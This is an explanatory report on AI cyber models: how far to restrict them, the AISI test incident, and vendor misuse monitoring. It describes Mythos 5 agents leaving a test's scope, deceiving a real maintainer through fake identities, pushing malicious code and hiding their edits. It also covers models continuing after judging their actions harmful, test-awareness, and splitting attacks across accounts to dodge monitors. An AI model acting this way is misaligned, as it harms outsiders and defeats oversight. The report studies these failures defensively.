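### The argument that restriction mainly hurts defenders

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, went further than his company's disclosure. He argued that during an attack "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads" or getting the company's account flagged (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). He added, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." On social media, he called for more powerful models without restrictions for all defenders, "not just a few selected ones".

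Delangue runs a business built on open models and had opposed limits on them before the attack, so his general conclusion is no surprise. His complaint about the refusals is more credible because it fits what Anthropic had published about its own filters. Others without his commercial interest drew similar conclusions. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage". *The safety penalty*, by Talos researchers at the networking company Cisco, calls this "guardrail asymmetry" and argues that attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse them, while most defenders don't have that option.

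In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and chief information security officer of the security company Aisle, made a more careful version of the argument. She began with the best case she could make for restriction. A capable model increases the number of people who can carry out sophisticated attacks, because it puts years of expertise into a tool that anyone can use. Elite government hackers are not the main concern, since they already have advanced skills. Restrictions won't stop the most determined attackers, but they can raise costs and reduce the number who can quickly turn a new technique into a weapon. Baloo compared them to export controls on advanced hardware, "imperfect, but potentially useful for buying time".

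She thinks this argument fails in practice because defenders need the same abilities. A team can't judge how urgent a flaw is without understanding how somebody would attack it, and a model that helps to write exploits also helps with repairs and incident response. In her view, policymakers wrongly assume that attackers and defenders start from similar positions. Defenders are short of time, staff and tools, and need approval for budgets and purchases, so an extra obstacle slows them more than it slows attackers.

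Baloo also pointed to the export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which she said "primarily delayed defenders". The comparison is useful but incomplete, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, whereas a model that writes exploits also lets its user damage other people's systems. Governments therefore have a stronger reason to restrict such models than they had to restrict encryption, even if the restrictions again prove clumsy.

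Her most useful suggestion is to ask whether the total benefit to defenders outweighs the advantage to attackers, since nearly every security tool could help an attacker. The US government makes a similar judgement when it finds a software flaw and must decide whether to keep it secret for its own use or have it fixed. The answer may vary by ability. Explaining an exploit already in a victim's logs helps most attackers little, whereas writing a new exploit for a widely used browser could help them a great deal.

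The Hugging Face breach is weaker evidence for the asymmetry between attackers and defenders than it first appeared. On 16 July, Hugging Face suspected that the attacker had used either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one. The attacker turned out to be OpenAI's models running with reduced safeguards, including a prototype that criminals could not have rented. The attack therefore shows how much damage such models can do without their usual safeguards, which is an argument for restricting them.

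Two other reports give better evidence that criminals already have capable tools. Earlier in July, the security company Sysdig reported what it considered the first fully autonomous ransomware attack in the real world. Cisco Talos described how state-backed groups, after vendors banned them, moved to models on their own machines.

Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, accepted that US safeguards were giving Chinese companies a commercial opening, but did not want American vendors simply to remove the safeguards. He told Reuters that vendors should replace uniform refusals with "controlled capability allocation", which means something like verified access. His proposal addresses Olejnik's objection better than Delangue's, because Delangue objects to having to ask permission at all.

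### How much protection a delay still gives

The case for restriction depends heavily on how long attackers have to wait for an equally good unrestricted model. In May the difference between models was large. ExploitGym, from four universities and research institutes, tested whether models could turn 898 known vulnerabilities into working exploits. Willison quotes the results.

| Model | Exploits completed | Share of 898 tasks |
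|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6.0% |
| Each of the others tested | Fewer than 15 | Under 1.7% |

A vendor that controlled access to one of the two leading models was therefore withholding an ability that was hard to find elsewhere. Attackers limited to a model outside the top three would have completed less than a tenth as many exploits as Mythos Preview did.

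The lead has not lasted long in other tests. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, and Forlini relayed Business Insider's assessment that it was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed the attack, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model at the time. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in a blind comparison of code for web pages. That result is weak evidence of an ability to break into systems, and GLM-5.2's general parity with Opus 4.8 is less alarming because Opus 4.8 did poorly on Firefox exploits.

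AISI's measurements are more relevant because they cover cyber tasks. They put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held after the summer, an open-weight model as capable as April's Mythos Preview should have appeared between August and November 2026.

A delay of this length still protects some organisations. Suppose a software company with access to a restricted model finds a flaw in the first month, and its customers install the patch by the third. If attackers get an equally good model in the sixth month, they are three months too late. But if a hospital doesn't install the patch until the eighth month, attackers have two months to use the flaw against it. Defenders whom the vendor hasn't admitted also have to wait for an equally good model, and those who maintain the software themselves may have no patch to install.

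OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* also treats the delay as temporary. It describes a limited window for strengthening defences before AI-enabled attacks become widespread, and promotes an open letter with 156 signatories calling for urgent investment. Baloo's advice to security chiefs assumes that the window has already closed: "Plan for capability parity rather than capability exclusivity." She would spend the money on faster detection, stronger identity controls and automated repair, which help defenders regardless of the model an attacker uses.

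Open-weight models also limit how strict a vendor can be without losing customers. When Anthropic's filters blocked the investigation, Hugging Face switched to a model that no vendor monitors. If many honest customers do the same, vendors will lose revenue and see less of how people use AI in security work. Strict filters still make sense for abilities that only the vendor's model has, but they mostly drive customers away when a free open-weight model can do the task equally well.

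### Before relying on a model without vendor safeguards

An organisation that keeps an open-weight model for emergencies first has to find out whether the model is good enough. The organisation can replay an old incident whose details it knows and check how many stolen credentials the model finds, misses and invents. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026), Justin Sherman makes the related proposal that governments should compare American and Chinese models with tests based on the experience of working security staff.

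The organisation should test the exact version it will run, because compression can make a model less accurate. Hugging Face used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which stores each parameter less precisely so that the model needs less memory. Most organisations could not run the largest models without compression, and even compressed, these models need specialist hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at half a byte each, it would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory just to load. A small company may have to choose a weaker model or share a stronger one with others.

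Investigators also need to check the model's origin. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, hidden flaws that someone could exploit later, but points out that banning them would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused. Running the model on machines with no internet connection stops it from sending evidence out, but a tampered model could still give wrong answers, so investigators should check important findings by hand or with a second model.

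An attacker who expects an AI model to read the logs can mislead even a trustworthy model by adding text that instructs it to ignore certain actions. The model should therefore be able to read copies of the evidence, but should need a person's approval to delete files, change passwords or shut down servers.

The organisation also has to supervise the model's use itself, because the vendor no longer does. A model that will explain any exploit to an investigator may also help a dishonest employee write one, and no outside company will notice. Before an incident, the organisation has to decide who can use the model, keep records of what they ask, and confirm that clients and regulators permit it. Hugging Face employs AI engineers and had the machines to run GLM-5.2 when it needed them. A hospital or town council that hasn't prepared would have to find the hardware, test a model and set rules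 for its use during the attack.

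## The UK AI Security Institute's test with vendor safeguards switched off

Hugging Face used a model without vendor safeguards because the hosted models had refused its work, whereas government testers remove safeguards to measure what a model can do when nothing blocks it. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 and other models open internet access and switched off the vendors' cyber classifiers. In a few runs, agents that were supposed to attack a simulated network acted against real people instead. With the classifiers off, the safety of people outside the test depended on how the vendors had trained the models to behave and on the limits AISI had set.

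### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models for a total of 122 attempts. The agents worked on virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out of them. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, but did not tell them to leave real people and websites alone.

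Agents took action against real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs of Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The other five models had no such cases in 44 runs. AISI counted 19 separate actions, most of them part of a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. The runs also affected each other, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate and later agents used the accounts it had left behind. The 21% may therefore overstate how often an agent would start such actions by itself.

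In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target uses. The agent created several false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When somebody publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages to real people and tried to plant instructions for their AI coding assistants.

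The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing it, and that avoiding it had depended on people being careful.

AISI noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, up to three days after the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. Its general security monitoring had flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. The activity might have gone unnoticed for longer if the agent had not used Tor.

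AISI stressed that vendors don't offer models to the public in this configuration. But vetted Mythos 5 customers also work without Fable's filters, and one could have recreated much of AISI's set-up by giving an agent a hard task and an open internet connection. Anthropic would still have been monitoring the account.

### Replaying the attack

AISI first looked for causes in the test itself. In some runs, an error in the task prompt had led the agent to treat going outside the intended scope as the only way to succeed. The error can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

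In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run against simulated websites. On long tasks, the software around a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and removed words such as "persona" that wrongly suggested the maintainer was fictional. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. At each of nine levels of evidence, they let the model continue 25 times, for up to 50 turns each time. Separately, they asked it whether continuing would harm a real person.

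After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm somebody real and was out of scope, but it kept attacking. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued in every replay.

A direct prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays (12%). With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 31%. The prohibition was in the summary, whereas an operator would normally put it in the original instructions, where the model might give it more weight. Even so, a written rule that fails 12% of the time would be poor protection for other people's software if it were the only safeguard.

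Mythos 5 often justified the attack by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. In one case it argued that an AI must be running the project because it contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In another it took dates in 2026 as signs of a fake world. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that allowed the task to continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that helped it finish tasks, but they had too little information about Anthropic's training to test this.

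### Whether newer models are safer

The same researchers ran eight models, with the cyber classifiers off, through 100 varied scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to break into it. The table shows how often each model then tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task. For cases where the model did not try, it shows the main reason for stopping that appeared in the model's reasoning.

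| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
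| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's models got worse with each release. GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it hit obstacles that a more capable model might get past.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much worse in the replays of the original incident, where both frequently continued the attack. The replays began with the malicious code almost ready to submit, whereas in the new scenarios the model had to start the attack itself. A model that rarely starts an attack may still finish one that another agent has prepared, so an organisation that passes unfinished work between agents shouldn't rely on the newer model to refuse.

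The newer Claude models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect a test of their alignment, meaning whether they respect the limits on their task. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. The newer models may have behaved well partly because they recognised the test. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its reasoning included a statement that the tool results were fabricated, so it might attack less often if it believed the websites were real.

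XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the model's awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues would not confidently attribute it to training. Until someone can separate the two explanations, a newer model's good score gives deployers little reason to loosen their own controls.

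### Anthropic's verdict, and its own incidents

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October, the same day as AISI's study. In it, the company confirmed that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the test's scope in nine runs, affecting real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the company as calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic also considered it severe overreach. The company therefore didn't attribute the incident solely to a badly configured test.

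The company's first response, in August, had put more emphasis on testing. In a statement to Axios, it called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents".

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases from the company's own tests, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One evaluation partner had built all the tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. In AISI's test, AISI had opened the connection on purpose.

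Anthropic found three of the four cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but missed the fourth because the scan left out some tests with internet access. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, gave 9.2 million of them a closer automated review, and found no other cases as serious. Reviewing transcripts afterwards can show how far a problem extends, but protecting the outsiders affected requires someone to stop the agent while it is running.

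### The rules AISI wrote for itself

AISI was the deployer in this test because it chose the agents' tools, network access and supervision. It paused its riskiest tests and worked on new controls with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's technical authority on cyber security. By 1 October, AISI was ready to resume most of its testing. AISI (2026) later stated the principle behind the changes, which is that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

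AISI committed to fine-grained network controls, under which staff must justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. Such limits could have stopped the incident at the start. An agent that can download approved tools, but can't open accounts or send messages, has no way to press a maintainer to accept its code. The limits also make a test somewhat less realistic. Human attackers have the whole internet, so a restricted test may underestimate what a model could do for them.

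**Real-time monitoring.** AISI now watches tests as they run and can flag or block actions outside the task. Such a monitor could have raised an alarm when the agent created its first false identity, perhaps days before the Tor traffic did. It needs to judge the agent's actions as well as its stated reasons. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, an Anthropic monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed one of the company's incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A rule that flags any new account on an outside website applies whatever the model's reasoning.

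AISI now checks that each task is correctly specified and that the agent can solve it by the intended route. These checks would have caught the faulty prompts and removed some of the pressure on the agent to look elsewhere for a solution. They would not have helped in the runs where the prompt was correct and the agent went out of scope anyway. AISI also now assumes that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and limits what the model could do if that happens.

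AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and admitted that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Two warnings came out on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action. AISI published its finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and OpenAI disclosed that its own test agents had attacked Hugging Face. If someone had needed to reapprove internet access for the July tests, both warnings would have been available. AISI has since changed how it makes such decisions, but this control depends most on people asking the right question in time.

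AISI describes the changes as a first phase, and in October it was resuming most but not all of its tests. By early August it had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It has also arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the incident's transcripts. This matters because AISI has so far been investigating its own mistake, with help from the vendor whose model was involved.

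### Australia's guidance for testers

On 12 November the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, advice for organisations that test models' cyber abilities or try the models out for defensive work. It focuses on tests like AISI's, in which an agent can run code and reach networks, or in which the testers have reduced the vendor's safeguards. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and AISI's replays support that warning.

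The guidance recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. For AISI, this should have included asking what an agent might do on public websites. Testers should also rehearse an emergency shutdown. AISI's shutdown worked well once AISI knew there was a problem, so a rehearsal would have helped little without earlier detection.

Another recommendation is to give agents few permissions and short-lived credentials, which limits the damage an agent can do with access its operator has granted. This would have been less useful in July, when agents created outside accounts for themselves and left them for later agents to find. AISI could cancel its own credentials, but it needed help from GitHub, which hosted the project, to clean up what the agents had left there.

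The Australian guidance excludes production environments, where organisations use agents in their daily work. It covers a bank testing Mythos 5 on a copy of its network, but if the bank runs the model on its live systems, it must use separate Australian advice on AI agents. AISI also hopes to develop shared practices with the leading developers, and says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not trying to impose requirements on them.

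### Who could have prevented it

Anthropic was responsible for how Mythos 5 behaved, because it had trained a model that would deceive a stranger to finish a task, and only Anthropic could retrain it. AISI was responsible for giving the model an open connection without monitoring the test closely. AISI accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and it contacted GitHub and the others affected.

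AISI could have prevented this incident on its own by blocking the agents from posting on public websites. Even if Mythos 5 had reasoned just as badly, it could not then have reached the maintainer. Anthropic had no equally certain way to prevent it. Its classifiers would probably have blocked much of the malicious code, but if Anthropic had refused to switch them off, AISI could not have measured the model's full abilities. Better training would have made an attack less likely but would not have ruled one out. Anthropic could also have agreed to switch off the classifiers only for tests on a restricted network, but it would have depended on AISI to maintain the restriction.

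A penetration-testing firm with verified access has a harder task, because its agents need to reach real systems. It can still confine them to the addresses in the client's contract. An agent that misbehaves within those addresses could damage the client's systems, but the client has agreed to a test and can prepare backups. The maintainer in July hadn't agreed to a test and didn't know one was taking place.

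## Monitoring for misuse when the customer keeps the data

AISI could read everything its agents had done because it ran the test itself. A vendor that wants to watch for misuse by its customers or their agents has to analyse records that may contain clients' finances, legal advice or patients' notes. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring customers of its strongest models to let it keep those records for 30 days, which many regulated businesses found hard to accept. Since late November it has offered some of them an alternative, in which the records stay in the customer's cloud storage and the customer's staff investigate the alerts.

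### Why single requests are not enough

Suppose the thief who wants the online shop's orders has three accounts. The thief uses the first to ask how the shop numbers its order pages, the second a day later to ask for help with a script that saves a series of web pages, and the third a week after that to ask how to turn a folder of saved pages into a table of names and addresses. Programmers often ask questions like these, so there is no reason for a classifier that checks only one of them to block it. But anyone who saw all three, with the same shop's address in each, would be suspicious.

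To make that connection, a monitoring system must still have the first request when the third arrives, and it needs something that links the accounts, such as the shared target. Under zero data retention, the vendor has already discarded the first two requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters a similar example, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in another asks about remote access and the security tools that can detect it.

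Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results even for customers with zero data retention, so it could notice an account with hundreds of blocked requests without having stored the conversations. The results would not help it detect the thief, because the classifier would have passed all three of the thief's questions.

Agents can also divide an attack among themselves. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a campaign against about 50 organisations that Anthropic described in September. In that campaign, one agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials across sessions.

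None of this proves that 30 days is the right period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic argues only for storing data for a "meaningful period of time". If an attacker waited five weeks between steps, a 30-day record would never contain two steps at once, though the wait would also slow the attack considerably.

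### The 30-day rule and the objections to it

The rule took effect on 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out, and Anthropic has applied it to every Fable and Mythos model since. It changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. Organisations with zero data retention had to either turn on storage wherever they wanted to use the new models or keep using older ones.

Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, nobody at the company can read the records by default. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they cannot alter tracks each access. Anthropic deletes the records after 30 days, unless a system has flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. For customers who use Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, the records stay with the cloud company.

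Many customers accepted the security argument but still could not use the models. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business that lets another company store its sensitive data has to notify its own customers and update contracts. Many firms must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Their own staff have the training and clearance to read these, but a reviewer at Anthropic does not. According to Help Net Security, the customers objected to who did the review rather than to the review itself.

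American hospitals had another option in principle. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a separate arrangement for health records, which allows data to be stored if encryption, access controls and audit logs protect it. But the arrangement does not cover Claude Code, the coding agent that a hospital's developers might want most.

Some organisations did without Fable. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models. The foundation declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private test questions.

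Anthropic predicted this reaction in its August risk report, which The Next Web quoted. It expected customers used to zero retention to dislike the rule, and said it could lose business if competitors didn't adopt a similar one. A week later, OpenAI announced it would keep offering zero data retention on its most advanced models. The Wall Street Journal interpreted this as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers.

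### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic announced its alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. More than 100 customers had contributed to the design, including every American bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Eight members of a group that represents large banks' security chiefs helped define who would hold the data and the keys, what the automated review could access, and when human review was allowed.

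If a bank uses all of EFS, the usual classifiers still check each request from an employee or agent and can block it. A record of the prompt and response then goes into storage the bank controls, such as its Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage account. The bank encrypts the records with its own keys, sets the access rules and logs who opens them. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.

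Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of these records. They look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into an internal database. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the checks and the data stays in that company's environment.

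If the system finds a worrying pattern, it creates a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security team can collect the alert from the bank's storage or through an API, and feed it into the software that gathers its other security alerts. The team has to open the transcripts to find out what happened. *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) adds that the team then reports back to Anthropic.

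Munish Kumar Sharma, chief information security officer at Wells Fargo, said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

This design should catch the thief if all three accounts belong to one company, because their requests are stored together. But a thief using keys stolen from three companies would leave one harmless question in each company's records. Anthropic's announcement says that detection needs to connect activity across accounts, but doesn't say whether EFS compares one customer's records with another's. If it doesn't, an attacker can avoid detection by spreading the work across several customers' accounts.

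### Who can use it so far

EFS took almost three months to reach customers. In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible organisations use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications. For those customers, it relied on the request-by-request checks it had called insufficient in June. Anthropic kept the right to withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

The public beta opened on 23 November to eligible customers only, and Anthropic's application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, does not promise access to everyone who applies. Customers can use EFS through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. In late November, Anthropic's product page for Mythos 5.2 still described EFS as not yet available, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* still says that it "will roll out".

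Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers who use it pay their cloud company to store and move the data. On the Claude API, they also can't submit batches of requests or run sessions on Anthropic's hosted agent service, so a security team would have to run long-lived agents on other machines.

A few features still work but fall outside the arrangement. If a developer has Claude run code in one of Anthropic's containers, for example, the container can keep its data for up to 30 days. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block such requests, so a bank that has promised its clients that Anthropic holds none of their data has to switch off or forbid these features itself.

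### OpenAI's version

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The system has the same purpose as EFS and a similar design. The main difference is what the vendor learns when the system raises an alert.

| | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's under an option in development |
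| Who holds the keys | Customer, if it chooses to | Customer; OpenAI staff have no copy under the OpenAI-storage option |
| Who runs detection | Anthropic's systems, or the cloud company on Bedrock and Google-managed Claude | OpenAI's systems |
| Who gets the alert | Customer, which reports back to Anthropic | Customer gets the full alert; OpenAI gets its category and severity |
| Who may read the content | Customer's staff | Customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
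| Who decides on enforcement | Anthropic, though it hasn't explained how an alert leads to a decision | OpenAI, using the category and severity |
| Status | Public beta since 23 November | In testing in August; rollout planned for September |

OpenAI makes one exception to its limits on reading content. When its systems flag an image as possible child sexual abuse material, the company keeps the image for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material.

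OpenAI also promised a technical white paper in September. It does not appear to have said since then whether the rollout began on time, so the comparison is between a product that some customers can use and OpenAI's plan.

OpenAI's signal lets it act against an account without waiting for the customer, but the signal gives only a category and a severity, so an authorised penetration test and a real intrusion could produce the same alert. If OpenAI suspended a testing firm by mistake, the firm could appeal. OpenAI says that sharing content with it is voluntary, but a firm that needed its account back quickly might feel it had little choice but to share.

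### How private the records are

Customers get much more confidentiality than under Anthropic's June rule, because the bank holds the records and nobody at Anthropic needs to read them. Unlike true zero data retention, though, this arrangement leaves the bank with a store of everything its employees and agents have asked, and an intruder who got into it could learn a great deal about the bank's weaknesses.

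Lawyers could also ask for the data. In The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said this did not affect customers with zero data retention because it had never had their data. The DeepLearning.AI article notes that neither vendor has said whether a court could demand records on a customer's servers in a case against the vendor.

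The same article notes that even if a company's employees can't see the data, its software can, because it has to decrypt the records to analyse them. This distinction is easy to miss in both companies' announcements. When the article appeared in September, neither company had explained how the process worked or published an independent audit.

Technical methods can make such a promise easier to check, and Sai Deep Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, discusses several in a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*. With confidential computing, a processor handles data in a protected area that the machine's operator can't look into. Remote attestation lets an outsider confirm which program is running there, so a bank could check that the monitoring software was the version it had approved. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the remaining problems. Neither vendor has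 published enough to show how far its own product uses these methods.

Anthropic's documentation leaves unclear whether the company can keep flagged sessions from customers who use EFS. It says that "even with ZDR" Anthropic may keep a flagged session's inputs and outputs for up to two years, and it makes no exception for EFS, which it describes elsewhere as a form of zero data retention. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that Anthropic keeps no copy once the data has reached the customer's storage. A law firm would want a clear answer in its contract before it sent privileged material, since flagged sessions are the ones somebody is most likely to want to read.

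### When an alert gets no answer

The customer also has to decide what each alert means. In one respect, its staff are better placed to do this than Anthropic's reviewers. If a Safety Case shows an agent attacking a server, for example, a bank's team can check whether the bank had ordered a test that day.

Someone has to review the alerts, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large bank's employees and agents run 200,000 sessions a day and the system raises an alert for one in 10,000. At half an hour each, the 20 daily alerts would take 70 hours over a seven-day week. That is about two full-time jobs, not counting the time spent dealing with serious cases. A bank can probably afford the staff. A small software company might have one person who handles security along with other work and might not see Friday night's alert until Monday morning, when some of the attackers in Anthropic's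 September report needed only a few hours.

The small company may be better off with the standard 30-day rule, if its clients allow it, because Anthropic's reviewers can then look at flagged conversations. In September Anthropic described customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a company could in principle keep its own keys and still allow human review by Anthropic. A company that still wants EFS can have its own systems automatically suspend an agent's credentials when a severe alert arrives. This would sometimes interrupt honest work, but it would happen even when nobody is awake to respond to the alert.

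A customer might also have enough staff and still ignore the alerts. Anthropic's classifiers would still block individual requests, and Anthropic could still enforce its usage policy. But its announcement and retention documentation set no deadline for reviewing a Safety Case and no penalty for leaving it unread. They also don't say whether Anthropic can tell that nobody has opened it. Without the transcript or a report from the customer, Anthropic would have to choose between doing nothing and cutting off a whole company over an alert that might be false. OpenAI's signal gives it slightly more to work with, since it could limit account suspensions to the most severe alerts.

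The design is weakest when the customer is the attacker. A company set up by criminals or spies would control the storage and the keys. It would also receive the alerts about its own activity, and could use them to learn which behaviour the system detects. The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies, while DeepLearning.AI understood that the 30-day minimum would still apply. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor its retention documentation explains what happens if a customer deletes records early or withdraws the key. The safest rule would be for Anthropic to immediately stop serving its strongest models to that customer, since it argues that it can't detect the most sophisticated misuse without the records.

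Anthropic's main protection against such a customer is its decision about who is eligible for EFS. The large banks that helped design it are very unlikely to be fronts for a spy agency. The risk will grow if Anthropic offers EFS to many more organisations, about which it knows less.

A dishonest employee at an honest company is a more likely problem, and the vendor's eligibility check can't catch it. The employee may work on the security team, which has the best excuse for asking about exploits and may also receive the alerts. A company can reduce this risk by having someone outside the team review alerts about the team's accounts, and by preventing people who use the model from deleting records of its use.

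## A test for organisations to run before connecting a cyber model

A bank can review its own alerts in a way its vendor can't, because only the bank knows what its systems are for. Nik Kale, a principal engineer who contributes to AI security standards, based his Cyber AI Acceptance Test on this point. He proposed the test in a June 2026 opinion piece for TechRadar, arguing that restricted access to a model is "only the vendor's admission process".

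Before a vendor gives a customer access, it checks the customer's identity and purpose. It has not seen the code, logs and tools the customer will connect to the model, so its approval is not evidence that a particular connection is safe. Kale thinks many buyers miss this because they judge cyber models like ordinary security software, by benchmark scores, false positives, supported languages and cost. An ordinary scanner only reports flaws, but a model that can also work out how to exploit them and operate other tools needs its own controls.

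Kale's test has five checks, each ending in a decision on whether to connect the model. The organisation runs them before the model has access to live data or systems. He doesn't want the same scrutiny for every experiment, since a sandbox trial carries less risk than live use. In his view, problems start when an organisation treats its live systems like a sandbox because the vendor has granted it access to the model.

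### The checks at a hospital group

Suppose a group of four hospitals, with a security team of five, gets into the entry tier of a vendor's verified access programme. It wants the model to scan its code for flaws, read its security logs for signs of intruders and, later, apply patches. (The group and its figures are invented.)

The group first has to decide which code it means. Its own developers wrote the booking website and the small programs that carry laboratory results to the wards. It bought its records system, so the supplier is mainly responsible for finding and fixing flaws in it, and the hospitals are responsible for installing the supplier's updates promptly. Hook (2026), in *Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System*, reports that Epic, which supplies such systems, used an Anthropic model to find and fix flaws.

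Kale uses "distribution" to mean who can reach the model. The group has to trace every route into the environment where the model works, including those open to the vendor's support staff, contractors and integration partners. As evidence, it would need a list of all accounts and API keys, naming the person or program that uses each one, and the vendor's written answer about its own staff's access. Suppose the list includes a shared administrator account belonging to the firm that maintains the hospitals' network, and nobody knows which of the firm's technicians use it. The group can't connect the model until it has replaced that account with individual ones.

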